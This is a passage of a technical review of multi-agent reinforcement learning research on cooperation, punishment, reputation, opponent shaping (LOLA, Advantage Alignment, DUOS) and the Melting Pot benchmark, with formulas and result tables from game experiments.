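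The agent also tracks whether its fines work. It divides the match into periods and checks whether defections became rarer or stayed near zero in each. The probability of punishing is

p = 1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed)

If fines failed in nine of the last ten periods, the agent punishes only 10% of defections.

In Coins, groups of these agents earned a combined reward of 24.6, but almost nothing when an untrained network replaced the predictor. Fixing p at 1 didn't change the reward, because the agents had learned not to defect and there was little left to punish. Adjusting p helped against opponents that always defected, because it kept the agent from giving up reward to impose useless fines.

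This approach has two drawbacks. First, it relies on a fine that most games, including the four Atari games, don't have. In Coins, the fine was 1.1 points and stealing a coin earns 1, so a full fine makes theft unprofitable immediately. In games without a fine, an agent has to punish with whatever actions the game allows. Second, the agent's leniency rewards opponents that ignore the fines for long enough, because they mostly stop being fined.

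### Reputations that agents learn to assign

In a larger group, an agent can also learn about an opponent from others before meeting it. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a method called COOPER to train agents to form and use reputations without telling them what counts as good behaviour.

Each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1. One network updates each score from what the agent's neighbours report, and a second updates it from the agent's last two encounters with the opponent being scored. A policy then uses the scores to decide how to play. Both networks and the policy learn only from the game's rewards.

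Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among nine fixed bots that defected unless the other player's reputation score was above 0.5. All scores started at zero, so the bots would have kept defecting against each other. A bot raised a player's score by 0.25 each time that player cooperated, so three cooperative moves were enough to make the bot cooperate in return. The COOPER agent learned to make these moves while the bots were still defecting. It then gave the bots better scores for cooperating, and as those scores spread, the bots began to cooperate with each other too.

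In a mixed group, the COOPER agent cooperated with bots that took reputation into account and slightly less with bots that always cooperated. It had learned to exploit the unconditional cooperators a little without ruining its reputation. None of these groups contained an opponent that defected regardless of reputation, so the tests don't show how COOPER handles one.

Song and colleagues also let COOPER agents learn together from scratch. In each encounter, a player could give up 0.3 points so that the other gained 0.5. In groups of ten, the agents cooperated 73% of the time. Cooperation fell to 40% in groups of 30 and 34% in groups of 60, perhaps because information took longer to spread. When everyone began with a perfect reputation, groups of ten cooperated only 38% of the time.

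Some groups settled on a strange rule: an agent lowered its opponent's score after cooperating with it and raised the score after defecting. Two such agents both cooperate in one encounter and both defect in the next, earning 0.2 points each and then nothing. If one defects when it should cooperate, it gains 0.5, but in the next encounter it cooperates while the other defects, and it loses 0.3. Its total over the two encounters is still 0.2, so it gains nothing by cheating. The scores work more like a record of whose turn it is to give than like a reputation. The rule is stable, but the pair earns only half as much as two agents that always cooperate.

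COOPER also relies on honest reports. When Song and colleagues let agents misreport the scores they passed on, cooperation in groups of ten fell from 73% to 47%.

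## Agents trained against learning opponents and mixed pools

Punishing an exploiter helps the agent only if the exploiter then changes how it plays. An opponent with a fixed strategy may never change, but one that is still learning shifts towards whatever has earned it more reward. The agent's play in one match therefore affects how a learning opponent plays in the next. Researchers call the use of this influence opponent shaping.

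### Teaching an opponent to cooperate or to give in

In the monster game, each player gets 3 points when the other player fights the monster, plus 1 point for attacking. If the agent copies the opponent's last move, the opponent gains 1 point immediately by attacking but loses 3 in the next round, so over many matches it will learn to fight. Both players then earn 3 points a round.

Now suppose the agent still answers every attack with an attack, but answers cooperation with cooperation only half the time, at random. An attack still gains the opponent 1 point but loses it 1.5 points on average in the next round, so the opponent will still learn to cooperate every time. But it now averages only 1.5 points a round, while the agent averages 3.5.

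William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies of this kind for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012 and called them extortion. The victim cooperates because it would do worse otherwise, and the extorter keeps most of the gain. By contrast, a player that always attacks gives its opponent no reason to cooperate.

### LOLA and the opponent's next learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built opponent shaping into a learning rule called LOLA. They compared it with a naive learner, which treats its opponent as if it will never change. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters, or adjustable numbers, that define the agent's and the opponent's policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected returns. After each batch of play, the naive learner changes θ₁ by

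δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises the agent's return fastest, and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent tries to raise the return it will get after the opponent has taken its own next learning step. It changes θ₁ by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The extra term combines how much the agent's return depends on the opponent's parameters (∇₂V₁) with how a change in the agent's parameters would redirect the opponent's next step (∇₁∇₂V₂). The number η is the size of that step.

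The coin-tossing agent shows how this works. Let q be the chance that the agent fights after the opponent has fought, and f the chance that the opponent fights in any round. In a long match, the average rewards per round are

V₁ = 1 + 3f − qf

V₂ = 1 + (3q − 1)f

A naive agent accounts only for the direct loss of f per unit of q, so it stops returning favours. The LOLA agent adds 3η(3 − q) to −f, because a higher q makes the opponent learn to fight faster. If q is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the added term is 0.75. Against an opponent that fights half the time, the total is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent becomes more generous. Against one that fights every time, the total is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so it becomes less generous. The same rule can therefore lead to cooperation or extortion.

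Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played Tit for Tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17.

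When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner still did better than it would have with another naive learner. An agent designed to anticipate LOLA's learning step gained nothing by doing so, earning −1.17 to LOLA's −1.14. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA.

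In Coins, LOLA agents learned to collect mostly coins of their own colour (around 80%), while naive learners took either colour. But the LOLA agents had to read each other's network parameters, which a real opponent would normally keep hidden. When they instead estimated the parameters from each other's moves, the share fell to around 60%.

LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when both players use LOLA. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that this error matters more the further ahead the agents look. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they anticipated only a few learning steps, but when they anticipated many, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

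### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplified opponent shaping by removing the imagined learning step. They assumed that every player learns to maximise its own return and that the higher the return an opponent expects from an action, the more likely it is to choose that action. The agent can then shape the opponent by changing the return from each of the opponent's actions.

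The method uses advantages. An action's advantage is how much more return it brings a player than that player could expect on average in the same situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …] A₂(t)

where A₂ is the opponent's advantage, γ discounts the more distant past and β sets the strength of the shaping. The expression in square brackets measures how well the match has gone for the agent so far. Its sign and the sign of A₂ determine what the extra term does:

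| The match so far, for the agent | Action helps the opponent | Action harms the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose βγ is 0.3, and an action costs the agent 0.5 points and gains the opponent 1. If the past advantages add up to 2, then A* is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and the agent learns to take the action more often. If they add up to −2, A* is −1.1, and the agent learns to avoid it. This is a form of reciprocity, but the agent learns it in training and, unlike amTFT, does not have to keep an account during the match.

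Duque and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition, LOLA's extra term is also a product of the two players' advantages. They proved that their own term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it cannot move two agents away from constant defection once they have settled on it.

In a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents played much like Tit for Tat. In Coins, Duque and colleagues matched them with a league of fixed policies, including one that always cooperated and one that always defected. The agents cooperated with the cooperator and with each other, and the defector couldn't exploit them.

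The third test was a bargaining game. Each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other, and both players bid between 0 and 5 for it at the same time. When there are two items and each player values a different one more, two players who bid 5 for their preferred item and 1 for the other earn about 4.3 each, while two who bid 5 for both earn 3 each. Selfish agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards did well with each other, but the selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents opened with high bids, gradually came to cooperate with each other, and resisted exploitation by a player that always bid high.

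The agent needs its opponent's rewards to estimate A₂ during training, but not afterwards. Training on the bargaining game was also unstable, so Duque and colleagues used the version of each agent that had scored best. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) left Advantage Alignment out of its tournament because the method hadn't passed the paper's reproduction check. Other researchers have adopted Advantage Alignment, including for language models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) recommends a version for many players, in which the agent adds up the advantages of all its opponents.

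### A pool of learners and random strategies

LOLA and Advantage Alignment both build an assumption about how the opponent learns into the agent's update. Meulemans and colleagues dropped such assumptions and instead let an agent watch opponents learn over many matches. But they still had to divide the players into naive learners, which updated after every batch of matches, and slower learners that observed them. In 2026, Weis and colleagues removed that division, using ordinary reinforcement learning and changing only whom the agents played.

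The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each learning agent plays half its matches against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random.

A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities, each a random number between 0 and 1. One is the chance of cooperating in round one, and the other four are the chances of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round. Tit for Tat is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

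Few of these strategies are worth cooperating with. Some react only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability a if the agent cooperated and b if it defected. Against these, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 point now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(a − b), so it is worthwhile only if a exceeds b by more than 0.5. If a and b are random, that happens one time in eight. An agent would do badly in this pool if it cooperated with everyone or failed to recognize the few reciprocators.

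Nobody tells the agent which opponent it has. Its network's parameters change only between matches, but the network also has a memory, which it updates after each round to reflect what has happened. The agent can therefore respond differently to an opponent that punishes defection than to one that ignores it. This adaptation within a single match is called in-context learning.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One, A2C, adjusts the network directly from the rewards. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains the network to predict the next action, result and reward. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimates the return Q(a) from each action a. It then chooses actions with probability

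π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(βQ(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the network itself predicts for that action and β, here, sets how strongly the estimates influence the choice. After every 20,000 matches, it retrains the network on all the matches so far, including 200,000 initial ones between random strategies. With either method, agents trained in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other.

### How two extorters come to cooperate

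To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages. They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. When they tested it against particular strategies, it quickly found the best response to each within the match.

Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent still adjusts its play to score as much as it can against its current opponent, so an opponent that rewards cooperation just enough can get it to cooperate for a low score. The new agent learned to do this. It earned about 0.9 points a round when trained with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 point each for two players who always cooperate. An extorting agent can average 1.25 in this game only if its opponent averages 0.5 or less.

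Finally, two extorters trained against each other. Each partly rewarded the other's cooperation, so both cooperated more during the match, and the updates between matches then reinforced this. The PPI agents ended up cooperating. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation too, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point.

In the monster game, two players who each toss a coin to decide whether to return a favour soon stop cooperating, and both average little more than 1 point a round. Yet fighting is worthwhile against such an opponent, because a player who fights loses 1 point and gets back 1.5 on average. As each player learns to return more favours, the other gains even more by fighting. Once they return every favour, both earn 3 points a round.

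In the mixed pool, playing against fixed strategies keeps the agents adapting to whoever they meet, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Early in training, Weis and colleagues saw both agents try to extort each other at the start of a match and cooperate more later in the match.

### What happens without the varied pool

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. In one version, agents trained only against another learner. In another, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start of a match whether it faced a learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the fixed strategies' probabilities. They ran each version from ten random starting points.

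| Training opponents | Told who the opponent is? | Result between learners | Reward per round for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners and random strategies | No | Cooperation | 1 each |
| Learners only | No | Mutual defection | 0 each |
| Learners and random strategies | Yes | Mutual defection | 0 each |

The agents given labels identifying their opponents met the same variety of opponents and still learned to defect, so variety helped only when agents had to find out for themselves whom they were facing. An agent that knows who it is playing can learn a separate response for each label. It doesn't need to work out during the match how its opponent reacts, so a fellow learner has no way to influence it.

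The version without fixed strategies is a slightly less controlled test for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also changed the matches used to prepare the network. They made no such change for A2C, which gave the same result.

Meulemans and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their slower learners. Groups that also contained naive learners came to cooperate, while groups without them remained in mutual defection. The naive learners made it profitable to get an opponent to stop defecting, and the other slow learners made extortion unprofitable.

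### Which opponents belong in the pool

An agent that learns to cooperate with its equals in this way may still take advantage of weaker players. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* presents DUOS, a network that updates the agent's policy after each 20-round match. In the first stage of training, 40% of the opponents were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later stages added opponents trained to exploit it, similar to league training.

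In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUOS agents ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. But when DUOS met a naive learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. The researchers then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed to its final policy from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so DUOS had induced the earlier cooperation by changing its play from match to match.

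Training only against opponents that are easy to exploit produces a worse agent. Two older shaping methods in the same tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER, had trained only against naive learners. Both had learned to dare in Chicken, and they had the two lowest scores of any method against copies of themselves. DUOS didn't yield to them either, so those matches mostly ended with both players daring and getting nothing.

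These results support training against a mixture of learners and fixed strategies, with the opponents' identities hidden. They don't show that such an agent would be a good partner for a person, who might adapt to it much as a naive learner does and be exploited. An exploited partner isn't always worse off than it would have been otherwise, as with LOLA's naive opponent, but it gets the smaller share.

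### From small repeated games to Atari

Weis and colleagues tested their method only on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each move is plainly cooperation or defection. Evidence from larger games comes from other shaping methods and is mixed. In Coins, the rule that DUOS learned amounted to ordinary reinforcement learning with no shaping, and it came third of five. The DUOS researchers attributed this to the rule's limited form, which could only scale an ordinary learning step.

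Meulemans and colleagues had more success with CleanUp-lite, the game in which Morri and colleagues had agents clean a river so that apples would grow. Players can also zap each other, which freezes the player who is hit for a few steps. Agents trained with a mixture of naive learners and agents like themselves shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. When they played with naive learners, they got those learners to do more of the cleaning.

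Advantage Alignment has the best evidence from a game played from pixels. In Commons Harvest, part of the Melting Pot test suite, seven players pick apples that stop growing back if the players strip a bush bare. Duque and colleagues trained five current copies of their agent alongside two earlier versions, then tested five copies with two exploitative bots. Their best agent averaged 1.63 on a scale where a random player scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the game scores 1. No other method averaged more than 0.94.

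That figure is for the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The winning agent guarded a bush, zapped anyone who came near and picked the apples there with moderate restraint. When the shaping strength β was doubled, most runs produced agents that left some apples on every bush, which was better for the group as a whole but scored lower against the bots.

Neither game has a shared enemy, and Joust or Space Invaders would add several difficulties, including how to fill the pool of opponents. Five random numbers are enough to make a usable opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a network with random parameters would play Joust too badly to help or attack. Designers would first have to train competent helpers and attackers, perhaps with the cooperative and selfish policies that amTFT uses.

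Time to adapt is another problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent sees a clear response from its opponent in each of 100 rounds. An Atari game at PettingZoo's default limit can last 25,000 decisions if the agent acts every fourth frame, but the agent learns nothing about the other player's intentions from most of them. In Space Invaders, the players share three lives, which leaves even less time to adapt.

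Punishment can also interfere with teamwork. This may be why it didn't raise the combined reward when Morri and colleagues paired their agent with a PPO learner in CleanUp-lite. The learner cleaned up an average of 189 pieces of dirt when the agent could punish, compared with 160 when the agent always cooperated. But the agent also tried to zap the learner about twice as often, and a partner frozen by a zap can neither clean nor pick apples. Similarly, in a game where both players fight aliens, a partner that has lost a life as punishment can't shoot them.

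## Melting Pot: testing agents with partners they have never met

Most of the agents described so far were tested in one or two games, with opponents that their designers chose. DeepMind's Melting Pot is a shared set of tests covering many games. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built it to find out whether agents that do well with their training partners also do well with strangers (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). The first version had about 85 tests in 21 games, for two to sixteen players.

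Melting Pot is relevant here because its bots include cooperators, exploiters and reciprocators, and nobody tells the agent which of them it will meet. None of its 21 games has computer-controlled monsters like those in Joust. The closest thing to a shared enemy is the river pollution in Clean Up, the larger game that CleanUp-lite is based on, but a player earns nothing for removing it.

### A game plus unfamiliar bots

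Leibo and colleagues call the map, objects and rules of a game its substrate. They make a test scenario by adding a background population of bots. The agents under test, called the focal population, may train on the substrate for any length of time and by any method, but never with the bots. They also can't update their networks during the test, although an agent with a memory can still react to what a bot does.

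Building a new test environment normally takes about as much work as building a new video game. In a multi-player game, designers can make a new test with little work by changing only the bots.

The main score is the average return of the focal players:

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's return, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, and m is the number of focal players. If two focal players earn 20 and 10 while six bots earn 5 each, the score is 15, because only the focal players' returns are averaged.

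The test draws each focal player independently from the trained group, so one agent can fill several places. This penalises groups with a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up, and two learn always to clean while five learn only to pick apples. There are always two cleaners in training, but seven independent draws produce fewer than two 36% of the time.

The scenarios also differ in how many strangers are present:

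- In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots. This usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives the arrival of a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal players, who often have to work out how the others play and fit in.
- In universalization mode there are no bots, and copies of a single agent fill every place. It asks what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. In the Clean Up example, the chosen agent is an apple picker five times out of seven, and then nobody cleans.

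Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal players and bots.

### How designers build and check the bots

The bots are themselves reinforcement-learning agents. A designer decides how a bot should behave and rewards it for doing so, for example with points for collecting a certain kind of object. The designer can base these rewards on events taken directly from the game, such as one player zapping another. The focal agents have a harder job because they learn only from pixels and their own score.

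When a behaviour is too complicated to train with a single reward, Leibo and colleagues train a network to pursue several simple goals and write a short program that switches between them. One such bot in Clean Up cleans only while other players are cleaning. Like amTFT, it combines a hand-written rule for reciprocating with learned skills for carrying it out.

A bot must also behave as intended with agents it has never met. Designers therefore train some bots alongside others likely to resemble the agents under test. They then run each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and reject it if it doesn't do what they trained it to do.

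A trustworthy partner was especially hard to build. In one version of Commons Harvest, two players can live off a room of apples if each guards one of the room's two entrances and neither strips the trees. Ordinary agents struggled to learn this, so the designers drew an invisible line down the middle of the room and penalised the bots in training for crossing it. Each bot then guarded its own entrance and left half of the apples alone. This made it a reliable partner, though it had learned nothing general about trust.

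### Turning returns into scores

Returns vary greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them:

score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns that any agent achieved in the scenario. The lowest usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an "exploiter", which trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps to maximise its own return. In one scenario the random agent earned 1.9, the exploiter 55.7 and an ordinary trained agent 30.9, so the trained agent's score was (30.9 − 1.9)/(55.7 − 1.9), or 0.54.

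An agent can score 1 without playing perfectly. In a Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, the exploiters were also too selfish to clean and earned nothing, while one of the ordinary agents earned 28.4. The lower limit can also be misleading. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) reports that a random player does so badly in Coins that every trained agent gets a high score by comparison, although none of them had learned to cooperate.

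### The Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix comes closest to testing whether an agent can handle both kinds of opponent. Its 2021 version has the same payoffs as the monster game: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

Eight players walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with a beam, both get points based on what each has collected. A player with three green resources and one red counts as three-quarters cooperative. Against a player with only green resources, that player gets 3.25 points and the other gets 2.25.

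The player with the lower reward then leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the rewards are equal, the player who was hit leaves. A cooperator who meets a defector therefore earns nothing and misses a fifth of the episode. Players can't directly see what others have collected, but they can watch them collecting it. Each player keeps the same colour throughout the episode, so an agent can remember who did what.

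In the first scenario, one focal agent visits seven unconditional cooperators. It earns the most by collecting red and defecting against all of them. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a rational visitor's objective.

When two unconditional cooperators instead visit six focal agents, the focal agents should defect against those two and cooperate with each other. An agent that defects against everyone will also hurt the other focal agents, which lowers the group's average.

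When two defectors visit six focal agents, the focal agents need a different skill, which is to identify the defectors, avoid them and deal with each other instead. Agents can't choose their partners in the four Atari games, because each game has only one other player.

The next scenario puts four focal agents with four "gullible" bots, which look for players they have seen collecting green. The focal agents probably do best by tricking the bots into expecting defection, so that the bots leave them alone to cooperate with each other.

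In another scenario, one agent visits seven grim reciprocators. Each of these bots cooperates until partners have defected on it twice, then defects on everyone for the rest of the episode. Its victims may retaliate, so the whole group soon stops cooperating. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the agent cooperate until near the end of the episode, then defect when the bots have no time left to punish it.

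The bots in the last group are reciprocators that retaliate after a single defection. The same advice applies, but the agent can no longer safely test a bot by defecting once.

A visitor who cooperates can't tell these reciprocators from unconditional cooperators, which is the problem that Grim posed in the first section.

### What selfish and prosocial agents did in 2021

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. They trained a selfish version of each on its own reward and, except in zero-sum games, a prosocial version on the group's average reward. Each agent trained for a billion steps. They trained each version only once per game, so small differences in the results mean little.

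The table shows average returns for A3C in the Prisoner's Dilemma game.

| Other players | Focal players | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 8 | 7.1 | 20.0 | – |
| Seven unconditional cooperators | 1 | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 6 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Two defectors | 6 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Four gullible bots | 4 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
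| Seven grim reciprocators | 1 | 52.3 | 8.7 | 60.8 |
| Seven hair-trigger reciprocators | 1 | 32.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 |
| Copies of itself | 8 | 7.1 | 19.1 | – |

The prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones in training, but their training score did not reveal how vulnerable they were to defectors. When defectors took two of the eight places, the prosocial agents' average fell from 20.0 to 6.3, while the selfish agents' average hardly changed.

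The results with reciprocators are more surprising. The selfish agents' low returns with each other suggest that they mostly defected, yet they earned far more than the prosocial agents from bots that punish defection. Having seven partners probably helped, because retaliation is a weaker deterrent when there is always another partner to cheat. An agent that defects twice on each of seven grim reciprocators before they retaliate collects 14 × 4 = 56 points. With hair-trigger bots it collects only 28. The actual returns, 52.3 and 32.9, are close to these figures, though the match may be partly luck, since the same agents earned only 30.9 from bots that never retaliate.

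That doesn't show defecting was the best policy. The prosocial agents also did badly with unconditional cooperators, so they must have had some other trouble with strangers. Agapiou and colleagues point out that green resources run short when most players want them, which makes it hard to score well by cooperating. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial agents earned 20.0 when all eight of them wanted green.

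The same pattern appeared in two other games. In Stag Hunt, players who both choose stag get 4 points each. A player who chooses hare always gets 2, and one who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Bach or Stravinsky is a version of the concert game. The table shows the returns for OPRE.

| Game and other players | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.5 | 41.6 |
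| Stag Hunt, bots that choose stag | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt, bots that choose hare | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training partners | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, bots that choose Bach | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, bots that choose Stravinsky | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Leibo and colleagues say the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This explanation fits the result with hare hunters, but not why the prosocial agents earned half as much as the selfish ones with stag-hunting bots, which are ideal partners. A bot that insists on Bach also isn't a defector in the usual sense. The prosocial agents seem to have become too used to each other's habits, as well as too trusting.

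Clean Up gave the opposite result. Selfish agents of all three kinds earned nothing in training because they didn't keep the river clean enough for apples to grow. The prosocial groups earned between 36.9 and 188.6 per player. When three bots that never clean joined four focal agents, the prosocial agents' returns dropped to between 3.5 and 28.4, and the selfish agents still earned nothing. If everyone loses unless somebody deals with the common problem, cooperating with free riders can be better than not cooperating.

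An agent can also be too quick to see exploitation. In another Clean Up scenario, four bots eat apples for the first 250 steps, clean for the next 250 and keep alternating. An agent that plays Grim would immediately treat them as free riders and stop cleaning for good. It would do better to take turns with them, cleaning while they eat.

Selfish training didn't prepare agents for attackers either. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and can break through the walls to take each other's land. Selfish A3C agents scored an average of 236.3 when they played with each other, but one playing with eight aggressive bots scored only 27.3. An exploiter scored 273.4 in the same position, so an agent could have learned to do well there.

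Across all the games, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent would have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

### Version 2.0

The second version grew to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per game instead of once.

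In 2021, V-MPO ranked first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, A3C, by then renamed ACB, moved up to first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers mainly attribute this to a component they had added to ACB for handling rewards of different sizes, which V-MPO already had. A ranking that changes for this reason is weak evidence of which algorithm is better at dealing with other players.

Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they scored higher in more of the mixed-sum games, including Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. In Collaborative Cooking and two of the competitive games, the trained agents scored close to random with unfamiliar partners.

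Version 2.0 also added a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with ten scenarios, in which the reward for defecting on a cooperator is 5 instead of 4. Here the agent can't avoid a bad partner, so the test is closer to the situation in Joust or Space Invaders.

| Partner | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates or always defects, chosen at random | Cooperates first, then defects if the partner does |
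| Always cooperates | Earns most by defecting, but can't know this in advance |
| Always defects | Recognises this and defects |
| Cooperates until the agent has defected once, or twice in another scenario | Cooperates |
| Plays Tit for Tat, with occasional unprovoked defections in one scenario | Cooperates and forgives |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | Stops cooperating after the change |
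| Defects until punished, then plays Tit for Tat, with occasional unprovoked defections in one scenario | Punishes, then cooperates and forgives |

Copying the partner's last move works in most of these cases, but less well in the last one. Suppose the match has ten rounds and the partner, once punished, starts again by cooperating. A copier cooperates in round one, defects in round two, and defects again in round three because the partner defected in round two. The two then take turns defecting, and the copier finishes with 21 points. An agent that punishes once and cooperates from round three finishes with 25.

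### Does the score reward exploitation?

An agent can raise its Melting Pot score by exploiting a partner that has done it no harm. The test designers say this about the agent that visits seven unconditional cooperators. In version 2.0's Coins, an agent paired with a cooperator also scores highest by taking coins of either colour. Even one of the reciprocators there punishes the agent only if it takes three of the wrong coins within 150 steps, so the agent can take two in that time without penalty. Someone looking for a safe partner for people would not want to reward such exploitation.

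Agapiou and colleagues partly answer the objection by pointing out that the agent can't tell beforehand that its partner is harmless. If it defects to find out, it may trigger a reciprocator's permanent retaliation. How much this matters depends on the mix of partners. In a plain ten-round game with the version 2.0 payoffs, always defecting earns 50 against a cooperator, 10 against a defector and 14 against a reciprocator that retaliates permanently after one defection. Copying the partner's previous move earns 30, 9 and 30. If cooperators and defectors are equally common, copying is better on average once reciprocators make up more than about 40% of partners. Reciprocators of some kind appear in six of the ten two-player scenarios, which is a good reason to be careful about defecting when the goal is a high total score.

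But this only makes exploitation risky. An agent that found a safe way to identify unconditional cooperators would still score higher by exploiting them.

Leibo and colleagues therefore propose secondary measures of what happens to the bots. One is the bots' average return, which would fall if the agent gained at their expense. Another is how equally the m bots share their rewards:

Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ)

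where rᵢ is bot i's return, with any negative return counted as zero. Q is 1 if all the bots earn the same and 1/m if one of them earns everything.

The prosocial agents did much better on the first measure, the bots' average return, than on the main score. Bots earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, except in Collaborative Cooking and the Chemistry games, where the prosocial agents hadn't learned the task. Prosocial agents usually didn't make the bots' rewards less equal. In Chicken, they greatly raised the bots' average return but made the rewards slightly less equal, probably because not every bot found a prosocial agent to exploit.

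These measures reveal exploitation but don't affect an agent's rank, so researchers who compete on the main score have no reason to improve their agents' results on them. Replacing the main score with the sum of everyone's rewards wouldn't work across the whole suite because that sum is always zero in a zero-sum game.

Later evidence suggests that a high score can come from something other than social skill. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the entries to a contest that used Melting Pot. They used labels for the social abilities that each scenario demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, they estimated the chance of meeting each demand and the chance of doing well when the demand was absent. The highest-scoring entries stood out most in scenarios without those demands, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity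 and at following conventions. The evidence is limited because some demands appeared in only a few scenarios and because the labels predicted the scores of several entries poorly.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a newer benchmark, judges agents against calculated solutions instead of trained exploiters. It has 20 games in which each player repeatedly chooses how much to cooperate. The payoffs follow explicit formulas, so the researchers can calculate reference policies, such as the one selfish players would settle on and the one best for the group. They report the percentage by which an agent's return is above or below the reference. These scores are easier to interpret than Melting Pot's, where the upper limit depends on how well an exploiter happened to learn. But as in Melting Pot, the upper reference is not a true ceiling. In five games about group effort, one learning algorithm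 beat it by 0.6–1.3% because the algorithm varied its actions over time, while the reference policy always did the same thing. The benchmark also uses fixed patterns of play to check whether a player can gain by ceasing to cooperate partway through a match. This tests whether the game allows exploitation, but not how a trained agent would respond to an unfamiliar exploiter.

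## The 2023 Melting Pot contest

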